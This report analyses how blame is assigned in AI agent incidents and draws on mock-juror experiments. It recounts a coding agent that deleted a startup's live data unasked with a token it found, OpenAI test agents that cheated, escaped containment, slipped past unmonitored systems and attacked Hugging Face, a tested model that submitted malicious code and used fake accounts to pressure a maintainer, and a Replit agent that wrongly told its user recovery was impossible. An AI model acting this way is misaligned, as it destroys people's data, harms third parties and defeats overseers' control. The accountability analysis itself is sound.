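1. On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. A login credential did not match.
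2. Without asking anyone, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the command at once.
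5. The volume held live customer data, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had alerted Railway on X within ten minutes. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. On Sunday it restored the data from a separate set of disaster backups it kept off site. Cooper told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Most of the weekend's disruption therefore came from the delay in reaching somebody who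 could help.

### Five chances to prevent the loss

| Link | What would have prevented the loss | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Stopping to ask when the credential failed | Training research, more interruptions for users, and no guarantee |
| Cursor's safeguards | Requiring a person's approval before commands that reach outside services | Slower work; users who approve without reading |
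| The access token | A token that could only manage domains | Some engineering by Railway |
| Railway's deletions and backups | A delay before deletion, and backups that outlive the volume | A few days' work and a little extra storage |
| PocketOS's own precautions | A nightly copy with another company; no powerful keys in files the agent could read | Probably an afternoon's work and a small monthly bill |

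The model's error was serious because nobody had asked for a deletion. Better training by Anthropic would help every coding product built on Claude, but it would only make such errors rarer, and a company with one database cannot rely on that.

Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. The safeguards Crane described were mostly written instructions to the model. The instruction the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code, and did not literally cover cloud storage. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He did not say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. If he had turned approval off, much of Cursor's share of the blame would move to PocketOS.

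Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one project or environment, but conceded that it had not made clear which one to choose. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because these limits mainly control where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains could perhaps still have deleted the live site's data.

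Railway's handling of deletions is the easiest part of the incident to criticise. Customers who deleted a volume from its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a deletion through its API took effect immediately. Crane wanted the API to demand confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. Programmers on Hacker News, a discussion site, pointed out that an agent would simply confirm. Crane suggested in the same discussion that a human should approve every destructive action, but another user objected that this would make it impossible to automate deletions. A delay avoids this argument because the data can still be recovered even if the agent is wrong at every step, provided that a person notices within 48 hours.

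Crane also complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete its backups, and a Hacker News user noted that Amazon's database service also deletes automatic backups along with the database. Others pointed out that Amazon offers a setting that blocks deletion, and that Google can keep backups for a period after a customer deletes a database. Railway was not unusually reckless, but its larger rivals offered better protection.

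Railway had also had a warning on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its data, when another customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were permanent, with no grace period.

### Railway's share and PocketOS's share

The easiest precaution PocketOS could have taken on its own was a nightly copy of the database. Programmers have long recommended the "3-2-1" rule of three copies, on two kinds of storage, with one kept elsewhere. PocketOS had one old copy. Crane said he would never have stored the token had he known how much access it gave, but ignorance is a weaker excuse for the backups, because he could have read how they worked before trusting them with other businesses' bookings.

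Railway was the cheapest cost avoider for its customers as a whole, because one change to its API protected all of them, including those who had never heard of the 3-2-1 rule. It had already built the same protection into its dashboard, knew that the API lacked it, and was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service. Abdelwahab's defence is that Railway's official connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and that this agent bypassed that connection. But any program with a token could use the API, and Railway had no reason to expect that only careful people would use it.

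Railway therefore seems to deserve the largest share of the blame, with PocketOS close behind. Cursor and Anthropic share responsibility for the unrequested deletion, but not for the missing backups. Cursor deserves more of the blame for the deletion than Anthropic, because it advertised protection against this kind of accident and could have put a barrier between the model and the command. Anthropic could not have known which keys PocketOS had left in its files.

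### What Crane and other programmers thought

Crane called the episode "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post, and a Hacker News commenter complained that he barely mentioned the model, although the model had issued the command. He did not blame PocketOS. On its website, the company attributed the outage to "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers", without mentioning the role of its own coding agent.

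Other programmers mostly blamed Crane. "The blame is entirely on the author," wrote one Hacker News user, who felt sorry for him but thought he had chosen to run agents without checking how Railway worked. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) accepted the case against Cursor, Claude and Railway but objected that Crane had left out his own responsibility. A minority defended him because Cursor had promised guardrails and customers have to trust their suppliers at some point.

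The programmers had good reasons, but they were judging with hindsight. As in the seat belt experiment, people blame whoever failed to take an easy precaution. Programmers can easily picture backing up a database, but few know what it takes to train a model to stop and ask.

The widely shared essay *AI didn't delete your database, you did* argues that Crane was avoiding accountability. It describes a similar mistake from 2010, when the writer deleted the main copy of his employer's code by typing the wrong command. A colleague reversed the deletion, and the writer's next task was to write a script to prevent a repeat. The story supports him on accountability, but it ended well because the software kept a history that let the deletion be undone, while Railway's API gave customers no way to undo one.

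### Who was in the headlines

Few people mentioned OpenAI in the Deloitte case, but Anthropic's model was prominent in this one. Headlines in Tom's Guide (*'I guessed instead of verifying'*) and HotHardware (*Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*) presented a Claude agent as the culprit. Gizmodo was a little more precise, with *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*. The local television station 6abc named only Cursor, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

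Railway was largely missing from the headlines. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* came closest to including it, with a line under the headline about the cloud provider wiping the backups. An agent that deletes things makes a better headline than a missing delay in an API. Claude was also probably the most familiar name in the story, and Crane had mentioned it near the top of his post.

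Some reporters confused the companies:

- Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, on the trade site Tech.co, told readers under the headline that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". Further down, the article described Cursor correctly as a tool powered by Anthropic's model.
- Leib, for ABC, called Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", and described the safeguards that Railway had introduced as ones that Cursor now used.
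- Cape Argus (2026), a South African newspaper, reported that PocketOS used Cursor to help book cars for customers. Cursor helped write the software, and the rental firms used the software to take bookings.

These apparently innocent mistakes affect who gets blamed. Readers who think Anthropic runs Cursor will hold Anthropic responsible for Cursor's advertised guardrails, which Anthropic did not write. Anyone who relied on ABC's version would blame Railway for the agent and credit Cursor with Railway's repair. The distinction between the agent and its model also matters because experiments covered later suggest that people blame the component that acts more than the language model behind it.

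Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* correctly described Cursor, in one sentence, as an agent powered by Anthropic's model that had deleted the data with one call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

### The agent's "apology"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession. Mallett's headline and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) presented it as an apology, although the text Crane published contains no apology.

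When someone asks a language model to explain a mistake, it generates a plausible explanation from the conversation and the record of what it ran. That explanation can be accurate, but it is not testimony. The record of commands would have shown Crane that the agent deleted the volume, and he already knew that he had not asked for it. The agent's explanation that it guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment is much harder to check. Futurism warned that Crane's account was not entirely reliable because it relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. The essay *Bad Vibes* (2026) argued that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can.

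The same uncertainty affects PocketOS's share of the blame. The agent's answer implied that staging and the live system might have shared a volume. If they did, PocketOS had connected its test system to its customers' data, a further serious mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faulted the company for using the agent on live systems, but Crane said the agent was working in staging and used a token nobody had given it.

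Nobody seems to have measured how the "apology" affected readers, but it probably drew attention to the agent and away from the companies. In the path model of blame, people first look for an agent that caused the harm, and here one appeared to come forward and explain itself. Landes's *'I Violated Every Principle'* even had a headline about a "Confession of Digital Sabotage", which suggests intent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, also attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". But an agent can't pay compensation or lose customers, and its answer covered only its own errors, not the token's excessive reach or the lack of an undo.

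Programmers who dismissed the confession often then blamed Crane, which roughly fits the idea of blame leakage. One reader of The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, called generative AI a "blame sink" that lets everyone involved deny responsibility, then concluded that PocketOS was entirely responsible for the failure.

### Replit and Claude Code

A similar accident in July 2025 ended differently. The AI agent on Replit, a service for building and running software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the service. Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and that after the deletion it told him he couldn't restore an earlier version. He tried anyway and recovered his data.

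Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit had built the agent and also hosted the database, so it could not blame a separate cloud company. Cursor's makers were in an easier position because the most obvious fix in the PocketOS case was Railway's to make. A chief executive's apology is also more useful than an agent's, because he can order changes and customers can hold him to his promises.

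In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, had deleted some 48,000 files. Other users blamed the developer. Anthropic was both model provider and app builder in that case, so it had more control over Claude Code than over Cursor. If users assigned blame by control over the software, they should have blamed Anthropic more. One incident is weak evidence, but users reacted similarly to the PocketOS deletion. Programmers seem to expect one another to prepare for an agent's mistakes, whoever built the agent.

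### What changed

Railway made the clearest changes. By 28 April, four days after the deletion, it had extended the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through its API and delayed the deletion of their backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the incident prompted this. Cooper told ABC that the further improvements he was discussing with Crane were already in development, so some of the work may have begun earlier. Even so, the speed of the changes suggests that the delay would have been practical before April.

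It has caused some annoyances, though they are minor compared with losing three months of bookings. A customer named meirelon kept repeating deletions, thinking they had failed because the volume was still listed (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). In August, Railway's support bot told another customer that nobody could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026).

The delay does not limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab promised only to look again at how Railway presents the different types of token, so an agent that finds an account-wide one might still do other kinds of damage.

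One of Railway's other customers said in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that they had added a separate backup after reading Crane's post. Another thought that people who didn't leave a live key "in a random file" should be fine.

Cursor and Anthropic said much less publicly. ABC asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported no statement from either after Railway restored the data. Either may have made changes privately, but neither gave customers a public reason to expect the same model in the same product to behave differently.

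Crane's view of Railway improved once he had his data back. He praised Cooper for stepping in quickly and offered to help improve Railway's tools. He had thought PocketOS was protected, but he told ABC that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

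## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The PocketOS deletion had involved four companies, each of which could blame another. In this case, OpenAI had both trained the models and run the test, and no customer or user had asked for anything, so the only others to blame were Hugging Face and the AI itself.

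### Warnings before the intrusion

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company reported the attack to local police before it knew who was responsible. The public did not know who was responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

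OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together the sequence from the company's own disclosures:

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team had seen an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An automatic alert led staff to unapproved activity by agents in a test | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
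| 5 July | Another alert revealed a serious breach inside its own systems | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | It had not noticed that the agents were attacking Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, it confirmed that its models were responsible | Told the public on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one still running on 29 July |

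OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July looks the worst, because by then it had found a serious breach and only partly fixed it. Waiting would have done little more than delay a test result. By contrast, someone who saw a single agent online in May could hardly have guessed that hundreds would attack another company six weeks later, even if such clues look more obvious afterwards.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored the agents its own staff worked with, but ran models under test on a separate system that was not monitored by default. The day before its admission, OpenAI published a post saying that it now checked an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that it had not done so before.

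To its credit, OpenAI told the public one day after it was sure its agents were responsible, whereas Facebook kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica for more than two years. The law did not require OpenAI to do so. California and New York require AI companies to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Without the admission, people might well have blamed the intrusion on an unknown criminal gang.

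### OpenAI in the headlines

The press blamed OpenAI from the first day, but often blamed the AI too. Fortune wrote on 22 July that OpenAI had "disclosed something terrifying", and described models that escaped and carried out their own plot. Wired wrote about OpenAI's "rogue AI agent". Reuters published a story more damaging to management, reporting that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited both stories in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

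OpenAI titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title does not indicate that OpenAI's models had caused the incident.

Hardly anyone blamed Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

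The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it had found no sign of changes to its public models. People were therefore blaming OpenAI mostly for what could have happened, for instance if the agents had got into a hospital. This is reasonable, because OpenAI had the same duty and capacity to prevent the attack however much damage it did, and the harm stayed small through luck rather than care.

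### What "rogue" means

Two experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) differed on whether the agents had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said they had not, because the system had done what OpenAI asked, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and not malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

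They hardly disagree about the facts. The agents were trying to do well on a test OpenAI had set, in a way OpenAI did not want. But "rogue" usually describes an employee who defies the boss, and people tend to see a company with a rogue employee as partly a victim. Readers can then blame the agent and look no further, as many did when PocketOS's agent "confessed".

Nguyen and colleagues complain that AI companies use this language uncritically. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the incident was "unprecedented" and marked "an important moment for AI safety". By September the company was describing it to CyberScoop (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) as a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry". Neither statement uses "rogue", but both present the incident as something that happened to the whole field, which makes it easier to forget that one company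 left a test running.

### The argument about management

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agents had no intentions of their own, because a model's actions result from people's decisions. Managers at OpenAI set the goals and limits, and the company acknowledges in its report that it deliberately loosened the rules for some tests. It then failed to act on several warnings. Nguyen and colleagues call these conventional safeguard failures, for which companies can be held accountable, and see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable.

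They worry most about the investigations. If investigators start by asking why the model behaved as it did, the discussion will turn to a strange new technology, as OpenAI would like, and the company could then say that nobody had foreseen this. That would be much harder to say if investigators started by asking who saw the alert on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July.

This argument is persuasive about the July incident, because OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, which shows that they could be stopped. It is less persuasive about AI in general. Almost every machine accident results from human decisions somewhere, but that alone does not show that the people could have known what would happen.

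The word "rogue" has also done less to protect OpenAI than critics of the term fear, since people seem able to say that an agent went rogue and still blame its owner. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) used the phrase "rogue AI" in a press release that accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". It also called the episode an "AI lab leak", which puts the blame on the lab. Senator Josh Hawley wrote of models "going rogue" and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless".

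The framing could matter more in a criminal court. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that US hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents because they require a person to have intended the access. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears that nobody may be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

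### Why the models' conduct still matters

Others thought that the public was paying too little attention to the AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the first publicly known attack that AI agents had designed and carried out by themselves. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.)

Around 1,200 agents had cooperated in trying to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident at OpenAI's invitation. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, she called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases and warned that another jump like it could be very dangerous. Joshua Saxe,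 who used to work on AI security at Meta, said companies had run this kind of test for years, but in his view the models had become strong enough for a badly contained test to reach real systems.

If that is right, an inquiry into alarms and approvals alone would recommend better alarms but overlook the decision to build the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a US nonprofit, told Booth that even best practices may stop being good enough. Blame would then move up the company, from the staff who let a test continue to the executives who decided to build models they could not reliably contain. The strength of the models would not excuse the executives, because they chose to build models that strong. As Hobbhahn put it, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

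The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the models' past behaviour is some of the best evidence of what management should have expected. The OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its own models had gained access it was not supposed to have. A company that knows its models tend to break out can't easily claim to be surprised when they do it again. Nguyen and colleagues are right that investigators should ask who decided what, but investigators also need to study the models' behaviour to judge whether those decisions were careless.

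The outside investigation could not settle this. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI gave three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. To do so, they had to use an OpenAI model that had itself been involved. They could not examine the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning and OpenAI's slow shutdown. Their report also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in at all, but it chose what they could see, and most of what it left out concerned its own conduct.

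### The official investigations

| Who | When | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of 15 states | 4 August | Told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe |
| Alabama | 24 August | Subpoena, under consumer protection law |
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Early September | Investigation; 16 questions for Altman, due by 1 October |
| FTC | 30 September | Investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR |
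| California | August to November | Investigation, subpoena, then a lawsuit on 16 November |

All of them pursued OpenAI, and none accepted that the agents had acted alone. The Coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote of OpenAI's "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and its inability to control its products. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, says that the company "released" an experimental model. That is wrong or at best imprecise, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. The difference affects blame, because releasing a dangerous product is a deliberate decision to expose the public to it, while failing to contain a test is carelessness.

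Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee, criticised OpenAI for not doing more once its researchers knew something was wrong. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also objected that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. In his letter, he asked Altman who is liable when AI goes rogue. In practice, that is easier to answer here than usual, because OpenAI both built and used the models.

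The FTC's investigation is the broadest. It covers Anthropic, which had its own security incidents, and METR, which had examined OpenAI. An FTC official said that chairman Andrew Ferguson had been worried about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The FTC may only want information from METR, so being named does not mean that METR did anything wrong. But an evaluator that receives a formal demand for testimony may be more reluctant to help the next company, and there are few such groups.

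California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI built models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. The complaint uses the models' behaviour to show that the attack was foreseeable, so the AI's misbehaviour is evidence against its maker, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues feared.

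OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic give this some support, but the reply also implies that OpenAI knew about the problem.

The company pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that stray from their instructions. In August it had also said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That was a real sacrifice, and it came within weeks of the attack. But in September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit first by making technical changes that could make its newer models harder to monitor.

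### Ferguson and the tool

At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September, Ferguson said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes his promise to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when companies had claimed an AI slipped out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what people told it to do. In his view, developers who instruct agents in security tests that end in a hack should be liable for the harm.

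This is consistent with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case two years earlier, though some saw it as a change of heart. The FTC had penalised Rytr because its AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency dropped the order in December 2025. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes the dissent as an objection to punishing a developer because other people could misuse its tool. OpenAI was using its own tool, so Ferguson can hold it responsible as the user even though it is also the developer.

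Ferguson's account of the facts is a bit too simple. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Hobbhahn is right that OpenAI would have forbidden it. But Ferguson could accept this and still refuse to blame the agents. If a saw jumps off the bench, whoever made it or switched it on is still responsible.

The harder problem is that he puts responsibility on whoever gives the instruction. In the Hugging Face case that was plainly OpenAI. In the PocketOS case it was the customer, so Cursor and Railway would get little of the blame, even though Railway lacked a delay that could have saved the data. His rule could hold AI companies responsible when they test their own models but place much less blame on them once they have sold the models to someone else.

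So far, his view only indicates how the FTC may act. No court has endorsed it, and he has said that existing law should come before new legislation.

### A British poll

YouGov asked the British public who should be held most accountable when AI systems under internal testing get into other organisations' computers.

| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
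| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

Every age group blamed the company far more often than any other option. Among people over 65, 21% blamed individual staff, compared with 10–14% of younger people. Official accusations were also aimed at OpenAI and Altman, not at the employees who had advised against stopping the test. Elish's crumple zones need a visible person at the controls, like the Uber safety driver, and the public never saw one in this case.

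Some 64% of respondents also supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% supported stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry.

We can learn little from these results about the "rogue agent" framing. The published answers add up to 99%, so either the AI itself was not an option or almost nobody chose it. (Experiments that do let people blame the AI come later.) The most popular answer also combines building the system and deploying it. That makes sense for OpenAI, which did both, but we can't tell from the poll whether people would have blamed the builder or the deployer if they had been different organisations.

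### When the tester did not make the model

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October 2026. In the institute's replays of the scenario, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test had run with internet access on and the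 model's cyber safeguards off.

Neither the institute nor Anthropic blamed the other, though companies in a supply chain often do this. The institute's title accepts the incident as its own, and Anthropic strongly condemned its own model. But a government tester and a company that wants its models tested have reasons to stay on good terms, and no injured customer was asking either of them for money.

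The two accounts still imply different remedies. If the test conditions were the problem, the institute could have prevented the harm most easily, by keeping the model off the live internet or watching it more closely. Ferguson's rule would also make the institute responsible, because it set the task. But the replays suggest that the model would have attacked real people in other tests too, and only Anthropic can train that out of it. The institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model does not treat its situation as a test.

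## Whom people blame in surveys and experiments

The six episodes differed in too many ways to show why people blamed one party and not another. The harms were different, some companies were much more famous than others, and the public could see more of some events. An experiment can change one of these things and keep the rest the same. Such experiments have shown that people often blame the AI itself, which cannot pay compensation, and that the user's share of the blame depends heavily on which other parties are in the scenario.

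### Mock jurors

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, five researchers recruited 199 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and asked them to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over a loss of $100,000:

- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with AI, and a scammer played one to her husband.
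- A man with a kidney condition followed a chatbot's diet that a friend had passed on, added a fast that the friend recommended, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished manuscript to a chatbot, which later repeated long passages to strangers.
- An AI agent that was fixing a restaurant's website deleted the records of a shop on the same server.

The participants divided up the fault three times:

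1. They split 100% among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. They then split 100% among the other three.
3. The researchers explained how the law turns fault into money, and the participants split it again while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted records, where it had plainly done the damage. They blamed it in 16% of answers about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet, where the deployer had not caused the harm. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were barely more likely to blame the AI in the story.

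Some of their reasons resemble the argument about "rogue" agents. One participant gave the agent that deleted the records 65% of the fault and saw no need to blame its maker separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the agent 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

The experiment also independently tested Malle and colleagues' path model, which seems quite good at predicting who gets more blame, but not how much. Participants answered yes or no to most of the model's questions about each party. When those answers put one party further along the path to blame than another, that party received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But two parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time,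 compared with 27% by chance.

### Where the AI's share went

Three participants at first divided fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, each reassigned its 15 points differently.

| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User | What the victim can claim | What she collects if the user has no money |
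|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Shared them out in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Raised the victim and user, and lowered the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The dollar figures assume that each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000 loss. Although all three participants agreed about the facts, a victim would collect a little over half as much from the deployer under the third answer as under the first.

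The researchers measure this blame leakage in two ways. Under the strict measure, the deployer should take over the AI's entire share, so any combined rise in the victim's and user's shares counts as leakage. By this measure, leakage is zero for the participant who gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, 8 points for the one who divided it up, and 25 points for the one who lowered the deployer's share.

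Under the looser measure, everyone's share should grow in proportion when the AI is removed. The other shares total 85 points, so dividing each by 0.85 raises the victim's from 10 to 11.8, the deployer's from 40 to 47.1 and the user's from 35 to 41.2. Sharing out the AI's points this way does not count as leakage. Only the participant who cut the deployer's share to 30% leaked blame, by about 17 points.

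In total, 97 answers had given the AI some fault. By the strict measure, 71 of them (73%) leaked: 31 to the user, 23 to the victim and 17 to both. After proportional rescaling, 26 of 95 (27%) still did, with the user again the more common target. (The other two answers had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to rescale.)

A company is generally liable for what its employees do at work, and it would be strange if it could escape liability by replacing an employee with software. This supports the strict measure. In favor of the looser measure, courts commonly divide a bankrupt defendant's share among the other defendants in proportion. But an AI system is not much like a bankrupt stranger, because the deployer chose to put it to work, so the strict measure is probably closer to what ought to happen.

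It is less useful as a guide to what people think. Someone who has to turn 85 points into 100 may scale everything up without having a view on who should answer for the AI. The researchers also told participants only that the AI couldn't bear fault, not that employers answer for their employees. A judge who explained that rule might stop much of the leakage.

The 27% is therefore better evidence that people actively move blame towards victims and users. But it is a share of only the 26 answers that blamed the AI, about 7% of all the answers that passed the check. The researchers had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing anything new, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. Unlike a real jury, all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone.

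Participants put much of the blame on victims even without leakage. Once the AI was off the list, they gave an average of 64% of the fault to the man with the kidney condition and 41% to the owner of the shop with the deleted records, who had ignored two emails recommending a free backup. The programmers who blamed PocketOS's founder for his missing backups reacted similarly, although PocketOS had chosen the agent and the shop owner had not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also mentions Valerie Hans's work on business cases, in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of people who said they had been injured.

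### Do people adjust blame to get the payout they want?

In some US states a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing, and in others the cut-off is about 50%. Similar rules can make one defendant pay all the damages once its share of the fault passes a threshold. The third round tested whether jurors who learned of such a rule would adjust the fault percentages to help the victim.

Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) from participants who had learned of a cut-off crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the group that had not, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) did. After pooling the four rules and adjusting for earlier answers, results that favoured the victim were 3.9 percentage points more common among participants who had learned of a cut-off, with a margin of error from almost zero to 7.6 points.

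Those who did move a share across a cut-off rarely admitted why. One lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to let him claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it could have to pay everyone's share, by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story never mentioned. Similarly, an earlier study of real verdicts found that juries in states with a 51% cut-off were less likely to assign victims more than half the blame than juries in states without one, though it could not rule out that other differences between the states explained this.

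### An AI that robs a bank

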